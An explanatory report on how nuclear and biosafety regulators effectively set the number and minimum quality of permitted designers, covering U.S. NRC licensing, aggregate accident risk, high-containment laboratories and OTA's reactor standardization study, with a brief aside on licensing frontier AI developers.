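# How safety regulators decide how many designers to permit and how good they must be

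## What safety regulators permit, and how the number of designers gets set

A safety regulator is a public body that can forbid a hazardous activity until someone shows that it is safe enough. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation mostly decide applications one at a time. Together, those decisions also determine how many organizations design the hazardous technology and how good the weakest of them is. A regulator can set the number and the minimum standard openly, or leave both to result from its decisions on individual applications.

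Suppose a country wants forty new reactors and ten companies offer designs. A few have built reactors for decades, others are capable newcomers, and two have small engineering staffs and little test data. The regulator could set a minimum standard low enough to permit all ten, or it could permit three and spend three to four times as much staff time on each. Utilities build forty reactors in both cases. With three designers, about thirteen reactors share each design and any *generic flaw*, a fault present in every copy of a design. With ten, such a flaw affects about four reactors, but more designs could contain one. The *quality mix*, the spread of permitted designers from safest to least safe, also extends further toward the unsafe end.

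In practice, the number of approved designs or chosen companies falls between three and ten. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors in the United States, had certified seven designs by September 2024, though two of the certificates had expired, according to its *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs*. British regulators completed reviews of four designs between 2012 and 2022, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In August 2026, the U.S. Army picked five companies to put microreactors on its bases, according to its announcement, *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). Microreactors are roughly a hundredth the size of an ordinary power reactor, or smaller.

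Designs and designers need separate counts, however. The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* lists seven certified designs from only five applicants, because Westinghouse appears three times. One of Westinghouse's three designs, the System 80+, previously belonged to ABB-Combustion Engineering.

### Designers and operators

The *designer* is the organization responsible for how a hazardous system is built and for explaining why it is safe. The *operator* runs the finished system. For example, Boeing designs an airliner and an airline flies it. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 reactor, and the utility Georgia Power ordered two for its Vogtle site.

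Britain separates the role of reactor designer from that of operator. The company that submits a design, which ONR calls the "Requesting Party", takes it through Generic Design Assessment and pays for the work. This review comes before any choice of site. A would-be operator applies separately for a nuclear site licence. Before granting one, ONR checks that the site suits the design and that the operator can keep control of construction, operation and maintenance.

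The NRC also sets different requirements for designers and operators. *Standard Design Certifications*, in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its regulations), requires a company that wants approval for a design to be technically qualified and to have carried out a quality assurance program. *Combined Licenses*, also in the eCFR, requires a company that wants to build and run a plant to describe much more about itself, including its lines of authority, operator training, emergency plans and security. It also requires a utility that wants to use a certified design to get it from the company that obtained the certificate, unless another supplier has shown that it is qualified, which takes more than having the drawings.

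The roles of designer and operator can still overlap. The NRC's list of design certifications includes an amendment for General Electric's ABWR reactor, which an operator, the South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company, applied for. The Army's five vendors will build, own and run their reactors, so each is both designer and operator.

### Permits for a design, for a site and for operation

A *permit*, in the broad sense, is any official permission required to build, sell or run a design. American nuclear law divides it into separate approvals. Under the older procedure, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a utility first gets a construction permit based on a general description of the reactor, then seeks an operating license during construction. The National Academies, a scientific advisory body, describe the drawback in *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023): decisions at the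 second stage can force extensive refits of a nearly complete reactor. Part 52 (10 CFR Part 52), which the NRC issued in 1989, moves the hard questions earlier and lets different applicants settle them separately.

A *design certification* covers a reactor design without a specific site. The designer must submit an essentially complete design, except for site-specific parts such as the cooling-water intake, with enough detail for the NRC to reach a final conclusion on every safety question. The designer must also assume site conditions, with stated limits on factors such as earthquakes and weather. The NRC issues the certificate as a regulation, after public comment and a report from its advisory committee on reactor safety. A certificate now lasts 40 years, up from the 15 years listed in the NRC's 2024 backgrounder.

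An *early site permit* covers a place and does not require the applicant to have chosen a reactor. The applicant reports the site's earthquake history, weather, water and geology, the current and likely future population nearby, and any obstacle to an emergency plan. Instead of a finished design, the applicant gives the number, type and power of the reactors that the site might hold, or a range of possibilities. The NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* classes this permit as a partial construction permit.

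A *combined license* authorizes the construction and operation of a specific design at a specific site, with conditions. The applicant must show that the site falls within the limits the designer assumed, and that the design falls within the limits the site permit assumed. The operator may not load fuel until the NRC confirms that the plant has passed the inspections and tests listed in the license. An applicant can skip the separate design and site approvals, in which case the NRC reviews both as part of the combined license.

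The Vogtle plant in Georgia followed this sequence slightly out of order. According to NEI's *New Nuclear Plant Status*, a table from the industry's trade body, the combined-license application for two AP1000s went in on March 31, 2008, before the early site permit was issued in August 2009. The combined license followed on February 10, 2012.

An issue settled in one of these reviews stays settled unless significant new information turns up. Certification appeals to designers because one review serves every later site. It also tends to freeze a design early, and the National Academies attribute part of Vogtle's long delay to design changes that became apparent only during construction. They suggest that a designer could first build a demonstration plant under Part 50, correct what goes wrong and only then seek certification. A regulator can also issue a *graded permit*, whose conditions tighten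 as the hazard or the scale of use grows. For example, a company might run one small reactor under light conditions and face a fuller review before it builds twenty.

All of this describes the law as of July 2026, and the law is changing. An optional alternative, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It appears to offer the same kinds of permit, based on the eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*. In July the NRC also proposed to rewrite much of Part 52. Its chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

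### How a number comes about

None of these permits has a number in it. Under Part 52 "any person" may seek a design certification, and the NRC decides whether a design is safe enough without asking whether the country already has enough designers. Regulators seldom name a figure. One emerges anyway, by one of these routes or by several at once:

- An explicit cap, as when British regulators limited their design reviews to three designs.
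- The height of the *entry standard*, the minimum that a designer must show to get a permit.
- The cost and length of review, which can exhaust a designer that might have passed.
- A policy of *standardization*, which means building many plants to one design or to very few.
- A government buyer's choice of the companies whose first plants it will pay for.
- Nobody's decision, as with the American high-containment laboratories that multiplied without any agency counting them.

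Outsiders often find it hard to tell which route applied in a given case. Oklo, a start-up with a very small reactor design, applied for a combined license in March 2020, and the NRC turned it down in January 2022. The National Academies say the reason was inadequate answers to the NRC's requests for information, and that Oklo remained free to apply again. The refusal looks like the effect of an entry standard, but expense may also have played a part, because most of the money spent on an application goes into producing such answers. The National Academies put NRC fees for a license at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's own tests, analyses and documents at many hundreds of millions.

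Other designers left although no regulator had refused them, so the field shrank without any official choosing its size. The NRC's *New Nuclear Plant Licensing Applications* records that the review of the French firm AREVA's U.S. EPR began in February 2008 and stopped in March 2015. Mitsubishi's US-APWR entered review the same month as the EPR and remained there until March 2020. Toshiba withdrew its version of the ABWR at the end of 2016, after six years. Cost may not fully explain these exits, since a company with no likely customer has little reason to keep paying for a review.

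In the United States, the NRC says in its backgrounder that it "encourages" standardized designs, and it makes them cheaper to license the second time. Under hearing rules it published in November 2026, a combined-license application that uses a certified design can also take a faster track than one that does not, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The July 2026 proposal would weaken this encouragement somewhat. It would stop the NRC from ordering changes to a certified design merely to make plants more alike, and would give utilities more room to depart from the certified details, though Power Magazine reports that standardization would remain a goal.

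Buyers can control the number of designers much more directly. The Army had a panel of experts judge each candidate's technical risk, finances and management before it chose five. It has up to $2.2 billion to spend and expects more than 20 reactors. MeriTalk's *Army Selects 5 Vendors, 5 Sites for Janus Program* quotes an Army official as saying that the Army could withdraw future payments from a company that disappoints, give the money to one of the others or bring in a new one. The Army will also regulate these reactors, so the same department buys and permits them. Its choices may affect the civilian market too, because under a 2026 rule, the NRC lets designers reuse evidence from demonstration reactors that the military or the Department of Energy has already authorized. In Britain, regulators begin a design assessment only when the government asks them to.

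Regulators can permit a design that nobody builds. Utilities obtained combined licenses for an ESBWR in Michigan and for ABWRs in Texas, but in 2023 the National Academies identified only one Part 52 project under construction, the pair of AP1000s at Vogtle. The number of designs in use depended on what each utility independently chose to buy.

### The terms of a safety review

The regulator has to judge each design, however many designers it permits, and five terms recur in these judgments. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a designer claiming that its reactor can cool itself without pumps would set out the physics, the test measurements and the conditions under which the test results hold.

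*Defense in depth* means using successive barriers so that no single failure leads to a disaster. In a conventional reactor, radioactive material would have to escape the fuel's metal cladding, then the steel vessel and its pipes, then a concrete containment building. If all of these barriers fail, there is still an evacuation plan.

A *probabilistic risk assessment* uses the failure rates of parts, and the ways failures combine, to calculate how often accidents should happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site loses grid power once in ten years and that each of its two backup diesel generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the two fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the site loses all power about once in 100,000 years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence of failures they can think of. The NRC requires such an assessment for a certified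 design and another for each plant under a combined license. According to the National Academies, the NRC has kept its older, fixed engineering rules and uses the results largely to adjust them.

For a reactor, the main result is the *core damage frequency*, the estimated chance per year that its fuel is badly damaged. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, a reactor that runs for 40 years has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of core damage over that time.

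A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause, such as a flood in the basement that holds both diesels, disables several components, backups or plants together. If a shared cause disables both diesels once in every thousand attempts, the site in the example loses all power about once in 9,000 years. Each diesel is as reliable as before, but the estimate was wrong because it treated their failures as independent.

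### Developers of advanced AI

The choice between many designers and a few has also come up in AI. *Frontier AI developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They usually run the models they build, so they are both designers and operators, like the Army's reactor vendors. Some people propose that governments require these companies to get a license before building or releasing the most capable models.

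## How much total risk a set of permits may carry

A regulator can judge every application carefully and still end up with a total risk it never chose. Each permit adds another organization that might have an accident, which raises the chance that at least one will.

### How permits add up

Call the first permit holder's chance of an accident in a given year p₁, the second's p₂, and so on up to pₙ for the last. The first holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p₁. If the holders' accidents are independent, the chance that all of them get through is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

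1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the individual chances are small, the total risk is close to their sum. The formula fails if one fault can cause accidents for several permit holders at once, such as when their designs share a part.

Suppose a regulator has permitted three experienced designers, each with a 0.1% chance per year that one of its plants has a serious accident. The regulator could stop there, add seven designers of the same quality, or add seven that are each ten times as likely to have one.

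| Permitted designers | Chance of an accident in one year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Ten at 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Three at 0.1% and seven at 1% | 7% | 77% |

In the last row, the seven weakest designers account for about 96% of the expected accidents. If the regulator withdrew the permit of one of the three best, the yearly chance of an accident would fall only from 7.1% to 7.0%, whereas withdrawing one of the seven weakest would lower it to 6.1%. Improving the best designers would barely reduce the total, while halving the risk of the seven weakest would nearly halve it.

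However, a new permit doesn't always add to the number of hazardous facilities. In the earlier example, utilities build forty reactors whether the regulator permits three designers or ten. If every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the total risk is 0.4% per year in both cases, because a new designer takes orders from the others and adds no reactors. The total rises only if the newcomers' reactors are more dangerous. If seven newcomers build 28 of the forty, and those 28 are ten times as dangerous, it rises to about 2.9%. A new laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, by contrast, usually adds to the number already running, and so raises the total risk.

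### When to admit one more applicant

A regulator can't decide how many designers to permit from the total risk alone, because a 7% yearly chance of an accident might be tolerable for a technology that saves many lives but absurd for one that saves none. Under a standard economic rule, the regulator considers applicants one at a time and admits each one whose benefit exceeds the expected harm it adds, including any change it causes in the risks of the other designers.

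In an invented example, an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a fourth designer would save electricity customers $30 million a year. The regulator should admit the designer if its chance of an accident is 0.1% a year, which adds $10 million of expected annual harm, but refuse it if the chance is 1%, which adds $100 million.

Suppose the better of these two applicants sells so cheaply that the three established designers cut back on testing to compete, and each one's risk doubles to 0.2%. That adds $30 million of expected harm, which brings the applicant's total to $40 million. This is more than its benefit, even though its own reactors are as safe as anyone's. A new designer can also leave the regulator less time for each one, and in some models of competition between AI developers, rivals neglect safety to keep up. A newcomer can also make others safer, for example if its tests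 expose a fault in a pump that every designer uses.

The rule also explains why there might be a right number of designers. A second supplier breaks a monopoly, but an eleventh gives buyers little they couldn't already get. Yet each designer at 0.1% that adds plants of its own still adds roughly 0.1 percentage points of risk, however many are already permitted. At some point the regulator would have to refuse an applicant that is just as safe as those it has already permitted. The NRC has no power to do this under Part 52, and the applicant could fairly complain that it was refused for arriving late. A regulator could avoid this unfairness by tightening the standard for every holder as the number grows, though that is expensive for existing plants.

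Anyone who applies the rule has to put a dollar value on harm. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety tentatively proposed in 1980 that a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert one delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert one early death. The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Its figures were for safety improvements at a plant, but a regulator could use the same values to judge an applicant.

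### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted goals for the risk from each plant, based on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. For someone living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths. A commenter cited in the NRC's response to comments on Part 53 (NRC 2026) puts the resulting limits at 5 in 10 million per year for early death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

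These goals do not include the better-known figure, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year). The advisory committee had used that figure in 1980 as a trial goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. Given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, the committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a reactor was much safer than that. It therefore also proposed a limit on how often a melted core should lead to a large release. One commissioner wanted a core damage figure in the 1986 statement. In May 1987 the committee proposed 1 in 10,000 again, as a subsidiary objective (NRC 1997).

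In 1996 the committee asked the Commission to promote the figure to a fundamental goal, and in 2000 the NRC declined. An NRC document (2000) gives one argument against promotion, that the agency's mission is to protect the public and the environment, while the licensee is responsible for the safety of the reactor itself. The NRC's staff were to use the goals generically, "not to make specific licensing decisions".

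None of these figures limits the total risk from all reactors. The health goals concern a person who lives near one plant, and a new plant 500 miles away doesn't change that person's risk. The core damage figure applies to one reactor at a time. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, core damage would occur at one of them about every 23 years. With three times as many reactors, it would occur about every eight years, even though every reactor would still meet the figure. To keep the interval at 23 years, each reactor's chance of core damage would have to fall by two-thirds.

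There have been three well-known core damage accidents at power plants since 1979: Three Mile Island that year, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one every 16 years. Three accidents are far too few to establish a rate, and many of the world's reactors never had to meet an American objective, but this record is no reason to think the calculation is far too pessimistic.

According to the NRC's 1997 account, the Commission hoped in its 1986 statement to be reasonably sure that no plant in the American fleet would have a severe core damage accident. A hundred reactors that each just meet the 1 in 10,000 figure have about a one in three chance of at least one such accident over 40 years, which seems too high to meet that hope. Reactors with much lower core damage frequencies would reduce the chance, but the NRC never turned the hope into a limit on the fleet's total risk.

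There is a decent case for limiting the risk from each plant but not the total. More reactors produce more electricity, and if each one replaces a more harmful coal plant, total harm falls as reactors are added. The advisory committee reasoned this way in 1980, when it proposed a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, about a year's output from one large reactor, and an upper limit of ten. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes between 10 and 200 deaths for the same amount of electricity. Under such a limit, the number of deaths society accepts grows with the amount of electricity it gets.

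The argument is weaker where the damage from a single accident far exceeds the value of what one plant produces. If an accident anywhere would lead governments to close safe reactors everywhere, the public would lose far more than the failed plant's electricity, so the number of chances for such an accident matters a great deal.

### Which criteria apply to new designs in 2026

A designer that uses the NRC's optional Part 53 rules must meet a fixed dose limit for a standard set of serious accidents. The limit near the plant is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over two hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For other accidents, the designer proposes its own measure of total risk and its own target, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. The designer doesn't have to meet the 1986 health goals or any fixed core damage frequency.

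The 1986 goals remain one acceptable choice. Core damage frequency is another, but the NRC says it may mean little for some designs, such as reactors whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt and so has no solid core to damage. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) notes that the risk assessment should cover the effects of several reactor modules on one another. Risks are therefore added together only across reactors within the same plant.

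Commenters disliked the open-endedness. One feared that the NRC would hold similar applicants to different standards. Another wrote that the rule did not address the "key question" of whether one reactor is safer than another. The NRC replied that it judges each reactor independently and does not establish safety by comparison, and that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'" This is a reasonable way to judge a single application, but a regulator can't easily sum the risks of ten designs if their designers have measured risk in ten different ways.

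The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) may narrow the choice by describing risk measures and targets that its staff would accept. The comment period closed on September 21. Power Magazine reports that the July proposal to rewrite the older procedures would also bring them into line with Part 53. Some critics of the rule that lets designers reuse military and Energy Department evidence worry that those departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC responds that applicants must still meet all of its own requirements, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

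Britain has a longer tradition of tying the permitted frequency of an accident to its size. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed such a criterion in 1967, measuring size by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Today ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the guide its inspectors use, give targets in pairs, with an upper level that a new plant should at least meet and a much lower objective. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the objective is 1 in 10 million. Unlike the American health goals, these targets cover large disasters directly. They still apply to each site separately, so ten sites at the upper level would together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident per year.

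### American high-containment laboratories

Nuclear regulators know how many reactors they have permitted, but the United States built many *high-containment laboratories*, which work on dangerous microbes, without knowing how many there were. These are biosafety level 3 laboratories, which handle agents such as anthrax and West Nile virus, and level 4 laboratories, which handle agents such as Ebola.

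The expansion of high-containment laboratories began in the 1990s and sped up after the anthrax attacks of 2001, when the government started to spend about $1 billion a year on new biodefense research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, investigated the results in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). Several agencies had paid for laboratories over several budget cycles, each according to its own idea of what it needed. No law covered all of the laboratories, and only those that held listed dangerous agents had to register with the government.

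The GAO surveyed twelve federal agencies and found none responsible for tracking the whole expansion of high-containment laboratories or determining its aggregate risk. Nobody could tell whether the country had too many of these laboratories or too few. The Scientist noted that Britain, by contrast, required a central body to approve or license each new high-containment laboratory.

The GAO recommended that the president's National Security Advisor name a single body to determine how many laboratories the country needed, where they should be, what their missions should be, how much risk they carried together and what oversight they required. The body would also develop national standards for building and running them. One aim was to keep the number of potentially dangerous laboratories "no greater than necessary".

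White House security staff told the GAO that devoting resources to a single body was not in the best interests of national security, but did not explain how they had reached that view. The president's science office called the proposed assessment unnecessarily broad and cumbersome, though it supported periodic reviews of the country's biodefense research needs.

The number of registered high-containment laboratories grew about 10%, from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. The science office disputed both that the laboratories had expanded and that the overall risk had increased. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) replied that every laboratory has some risk of an accident, so each one adds to the chance of an accident somewhere in the country, even if new safety equipment makes its own risk small. The GAO did not say how much the overall risk had increased.

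The GAO slightly overstated its case in writing that more laboratories "necessarily" mean more total risk, which is true only if the older laboratories stay open and remain as dangerous as before. If a country closes ten old laboratories, each with a 1% yearly chance of an accident, and opens twenty new ones at 0.1% each, the yearly chance of at least one accident falls from about 10% to 2%. The GAO also left out the benefits, such as vaccines that might prevent far more deaths than a laboratory accident would cause, though nobody in the government had compared the benefits with the risks.

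The accident record is weak evidence at best that accidents increase with the number of laboratories. Claims Journal (2007) relayed an Associated Press count of more than 100 accidents and missing shipments since 2003, with the number rising as more laboratories did the work. Nobody had died. Some laboratories had failed to report accidents as the law required, so the true number was higher, and better reporting could explain part of the rise.

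Ordinary building work caused some failures. Workers digging next to a new biosafety level 4 laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta cut a buried grounding cable, and managers didn't notice until they investigated a later power failure. Nothing escaped, but the Government Accountability Office used the case to argue for national building standards because local codes had not required anyone to check the cable.

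In July 2014, after safety lapses at CDC laboratories, the GAO still found no federal body in charge of strategic planning and described the oversight as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. In a later report, the GAO concluded that even the program for listed agents lacked key elements of effective oversight, according to The Scientist.

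The GAO now lists its recommendation for a single body as closed and not implemented. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024), an analysis for Congress, still treats a common biosafety framework as an option Congress could choose. The GAO's February 2026 review, *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, instead compares American guidance with that of other large economies. Adding up risk across borders would be harder still, because nineteen countries and Taiwan have level 4 laboratories and four more countries are planning or building them, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report*.

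### Whether the estimates are good enough to add

A skeptic can object that nobody knows these probabilities. Reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate the probabilities from past cases, and a probabilistic risk assessment leaves out whatever its analysts failed to think of. When a commenter on Part 53 quoted a warning that new accident scenarios will always turn up, the NRC agreed. Laboratories have even less evidence to work from. Adding ten doubtful estimates might only produce a very doubtful total that looks official.

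The advisory committee faced this objection in 1979, when it first urged the NRC to set numerical goals. It accepted that risk was hard to quantify and that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It still thought numerical goals would give those judgments a useful yardstick.

Risk estimates can also rank options correctly when all the estimates are wrong. Suppose every estimate in the ten-designer example is ten times too low. The three good designers together then have a 3% yearly chance of an accident instead of 0.3%, and the set with seven weak ones added has 54% instead of 7%. The smaller set is still much safer, but it might no longer be worth having, since that depends on the actual size of the risk.

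The ranking is less reliable when some estimates are worse than others, as is usually the case. An established designer has decades of operating records, while a newcomer may have only calculations. A newcomer rated at 1% might actually be as safe as the incumbents, and a regulator that trusted the ranking would reject a good company for lack of data.

An applicant with little evidence is riskier than its best estimate suggests, though. Suppose the regulator thinks the applicant's true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and expected harm depends on the average. The applicant can improve its case by running tests that rule out the 10%, even if the reactor stays the same.

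These rough calculations show that seven unproven designers could affect total risk far more than anything the regulator does about the three best. They are not precise enough to help the regulator choose between nine designers and ten of similar quality.

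## One standard design, a few or many

The risk of a generic flaw is a reason to permit several reactor designs, but whatever engineers learn at one of fifty identical plants applies to the other forty-nine.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, examined this choice in *Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* (1981). Neither the plant's operators nor the NRC's staff had seemed to understand the reactor thoroughly, and some members of Congress expected more uniform plants to be much safer. The study compared four degrees of standardization, the most extreme of which was a single national reactor design.

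### How American reactors came to differ

Almost every American plant was one of a kind. Four vendors (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox) sold the reactor and the systems closest to it, which made up only about 10% of the investment in a plant. About twelve *architect-engineers*, firms that design and often build large industrial plants, designed most of the rest, including the piping, the wiring and the control room.

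By 1981 each of the four reactor vendors had settled on roughly one design, so most of the differences between plants came from the architect-engineers and the utilities' own preferences. OTA counted 28 pairings of a vendor with a plant designer among the plants under construction or on order. A regulator that counted only the vendors would have missed most of this variety.

Slow construction added more variety. Builders usually started with about 15% of the design complete, and safety rules kept changing during the twelve or so years it took to complete a plant. Plants begun from the same drawings a few years apart could end up significantly different, and some sites required further changes.

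### Why a regulator might want few designs

With fewer designs, the regulator's staff can study each one longer. A consortium of utilities called SNUPPS planned identical plants at several sites, and the NRC assigned all the reviews to one project manager and one team. The NRC asked about 150 questions per SNUPPS plant, compared with about 700 for a custom plant, and the licensing board did not reopen issues that an earlier hearing had resolved.

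However, the first review of a standard design can take much more work. OTA cites an NRC study in which such reviews took up to 12.6 staff-years and 1,060 questions, compared with 6.3 staff-years and 700 questions for a custom plant. At those figures, the NRC would save no staff time until the third plant, even if every plant after the first needed no review. The time saved may not go into safety either. OTA warned that a country with fewer designs might employ fewer designers, so that each design would get no more attention than before.

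Standardization also helps probabilistic risk assessment, because few people in 1981 knew how to do it well. An early American assessment had examined two reactors in detail, and the NRC then paid for studies of four more. In the preliminary results, the accident sequences that contributed most to risk varied from plant to plant. Because so many plants were custom designs, assessing one revealed only part of what could go wrong at another.

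Operators can learn more from each other's mistakes when their plants are alike. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reportedly had an incident that foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody issued a warning. OTA thought standardization would make it easier to see which incidents matter to which plants, though it would not automatically prevent such failures to warn.

The EPR, a large French reactor design, is a more recent example of shared experience. After corrosion appeared on valves at the Finnish EPR, the French utility EDF checked the reactor it was building at Flamanville, found traces of corrosion there too and changed the material of some parts. Inspections at the Chinese EPR found worn fuel components, and EDF proposed to supply Flamanville with about sixty reinforced fuel assemblies, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. EDF learned of both problems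 before it loaded any fuel at Flamanville.

A shared design can also make repairs easier. During the Three Mile Island accident, valves closed automatically to seal the containment building, but some reopened when an operator reset the system, and contaminated water flowed into another building. The NRC then had to find out which other plants had the same fault. Only some did, and each of those needed its own fix. According to OTA, this made the reviews slower and less thorough.

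The evidence that standardization makes reactors safer was thin, although all of these arguments are plausible. OTA called the safety benefits "intuitively valid even if they cannot be demonstrated unambiguously." The best American example was the Navy, which operated 125 nuclear-powered ships with a good safety record. But the Navy also had strong central control and trained every operator at the same school, so it is unclear from its record how much standard designs contributed.

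The Navy also used more than one design, and had at least eleven classes of nuclear ship. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear program, told the commission on Three Mile Island that he favored more standardization but not one design for everyone.

### Why a regulator might want several

Copies of a design share its faults. In some General Electric reactors, steam released in an accident goes into a large pool of water inside the containment, where it condenses. The designers had not allowed for some of the forces this would put on the pool, and the oversight affected 24 plants with "Mark I" containments and 11 with "Mark II" containments. Inspectors also checked the nozzles that carry water into 21 boiling-water reactors of similar design and found cracks in 18 of them.

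These faults occurred in an unusually diverse fleet, so variety in one part of a plant does not protect against a fault in another part. Thirty-five plants can have different control rooms and piping and still share a mistake in the containment.

OTA thought that most such faults would have emerged at about the same time even with standardized designs, because engineers found them through operating experience or better analysis. With fewer designs, engineers could have worked out some repairs faster, but more plants would have needed them.

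Electric utilities had another reason to want variety. To keep their supply reliable, they bought different kinds of power plant, including different reactors. Several faults had forced groups of similar reactors to shut down, but the country had never lost a major part of its nuclear capacity at once. OTA compared a standard reactor to a standard American jumbo jet, every copy of which would be grounded if its engine mountings proved defective, as happened to the DC-10.

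Several designers also compete on price and can try out improvements without rebuilding a national fleet. With a single design, someone has to decide how large an improvement must be to justify a change. Allowing many changes means the plants are no longer identical, but allowing few means the country keeps building a reactor it knows how to improve. French officials listed this balance among the main difficulties of standardization, along with the cost of repairing every plant in a series.

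A standard design can also preserve a weakness. Each American vendor had a largely standard system for removing heat from a reactor after shutdown, and all the systems met the federal criteria. Because the criteria were too vague, critics still doubted that the systems were adequate for events such as a fire, and more copies of the same systems would not have helped.

### OTA's four options

*Nuclear Powerplant Standardization* did not treat the choice as one between a single design and complete freedom. Its four approaches differ in how much of the plant they make uniform:

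| Approach | What the plants would share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up existing trends | One reactor design per vendor and a few standard designs for the rest, giving 5 to 13 complete plants | 1 to 3 years |
| Common procedures | Terminology, operating procedures, reporting and training, but not hardware | Could begin at once |
| Safety block | The reactor and everything needed to shut it down safely, in four versions | 3 to 5 years |
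| Single national plant | Everything except changes for the site | 6 to 10 years to design, and about as long to build |

The safety block would give one designer, or one design team, responsibility for all the systems most important to safety. Vendors would have to design 25% to 50% more equipment than before. Critics doubted that all the vendors were ready for this, because architect-engineers had most of the expertise in designing containments.

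OTA concluded that the shared risks and institutional problems of a single national design could outweigh the gain in safety. Any undetected flaw would be in every new plant. Congress would have to change the law and create a new design organization, which would take over responsibility for improving reactors from the companies that then had it. The new design might also combine parts in ways nobody had tried, and lessons from the existing mixed fleet would not always apply to it.

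Antitrust law was another obstacle. The regulator wants as much detail about the design as possible so that it can review safety thoroughly. But if an approved design specifies a particular company's pump, other qualified pump makers lose the chance to bid. OTA thought the industry could avoid this problem by writing standards through an open process, with public notice, open meetings, a balanced committee, and efforts to consult consumers and small businesses.

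The antitrust problem was most serious with a single national design. One or more of the four vendors might leave the market, and the others would become suppliers of parts. If the national design later proved disappointing, the country might no longer have a company able to offer a different one.

OTA's conclusion about a single design was a judgment. It did not calculate how likely a shared flaw was or how much safer a single design might be. OTA relied on background papers, information gathered by its staff and a two-day workshop. The workshop included regulators and outside observers, but also people from vendors and architect-engineering firms, which had much to lose from a national design. The conclusion may still be right, but a regulator should give it less weight than a measured result.

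OTA also described a compromise: a separate body would design a national reactor, with no commitment to build it. Regulators and utilities could compare the designs on sale with it. This would keep several suppliers in business, although an unbuilt reactor has no operating experience to confirm that it is better.

### Costs and learning

Economists have studied costs more thoroughly than safety. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, examined a trade-off between learning from similar reactors and from different ones. A country that builds only one design should get better at building it, but may never find out that another design would have been cheaper or more reliable. A country that plans many more reactors can afford to try several designs and then build more of the best one, but if it plans only four, the experiment may cost more than it could save.

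A country may also end up with several designs for reasons unrelated to learning. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* applied the same trade-off to China, which in 2000 was building eight reactors at four sites. Each site had a different vendor, partly because of a shortage of finance.

*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) compares the United States, which had many plant designers, with France, where EDF designed every plant. The data are 128 observations of construction costs, excluding interest, for reactors built between 1966 and 2002. French costs were available only for pairs of reactors, so each French pair counts as one observation.

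The economists estimated cost and construction time together, because delays raise costs and a utility can also pay more to finish sooner. They measured standardization with an index that adds up the squares of each design's share of the reactors under construction. The index is 1 if a country is building only one design, and 0.2 if it is building equal numbers of five designs (5 × 0.2²).

Experience lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer had already built the same model. The paper reports that the second unit costs 12.4% less than the first, but the coefficient behind this figure implies a saving of about 8% each time experience doubles. Experience with other models didn't directly lower costs and was associated with longer construction times.

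A country also built faster when it had fewer designs under construction. The main estimate is that going from five equally common designs to one would shorten construction by about 36%. In a larger set of reactors from six countries, the reduction is between 21% and 31%, depending on the model. The effect of construction time on cost is less certain. Construction that takes 10% longer costs about 20% more in the main model, but only 11% more in a version that also accounts for patents.

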